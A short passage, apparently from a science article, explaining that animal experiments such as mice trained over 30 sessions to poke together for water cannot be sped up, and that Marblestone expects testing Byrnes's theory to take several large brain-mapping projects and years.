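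Experiments on living animals will be harder to speed up. The mice that learned to poke together for water trained for 30 daily sessions, and faster analysis would not have made them learn sooner. Marblestone expects testing Byrnes's theory properly to take several very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.
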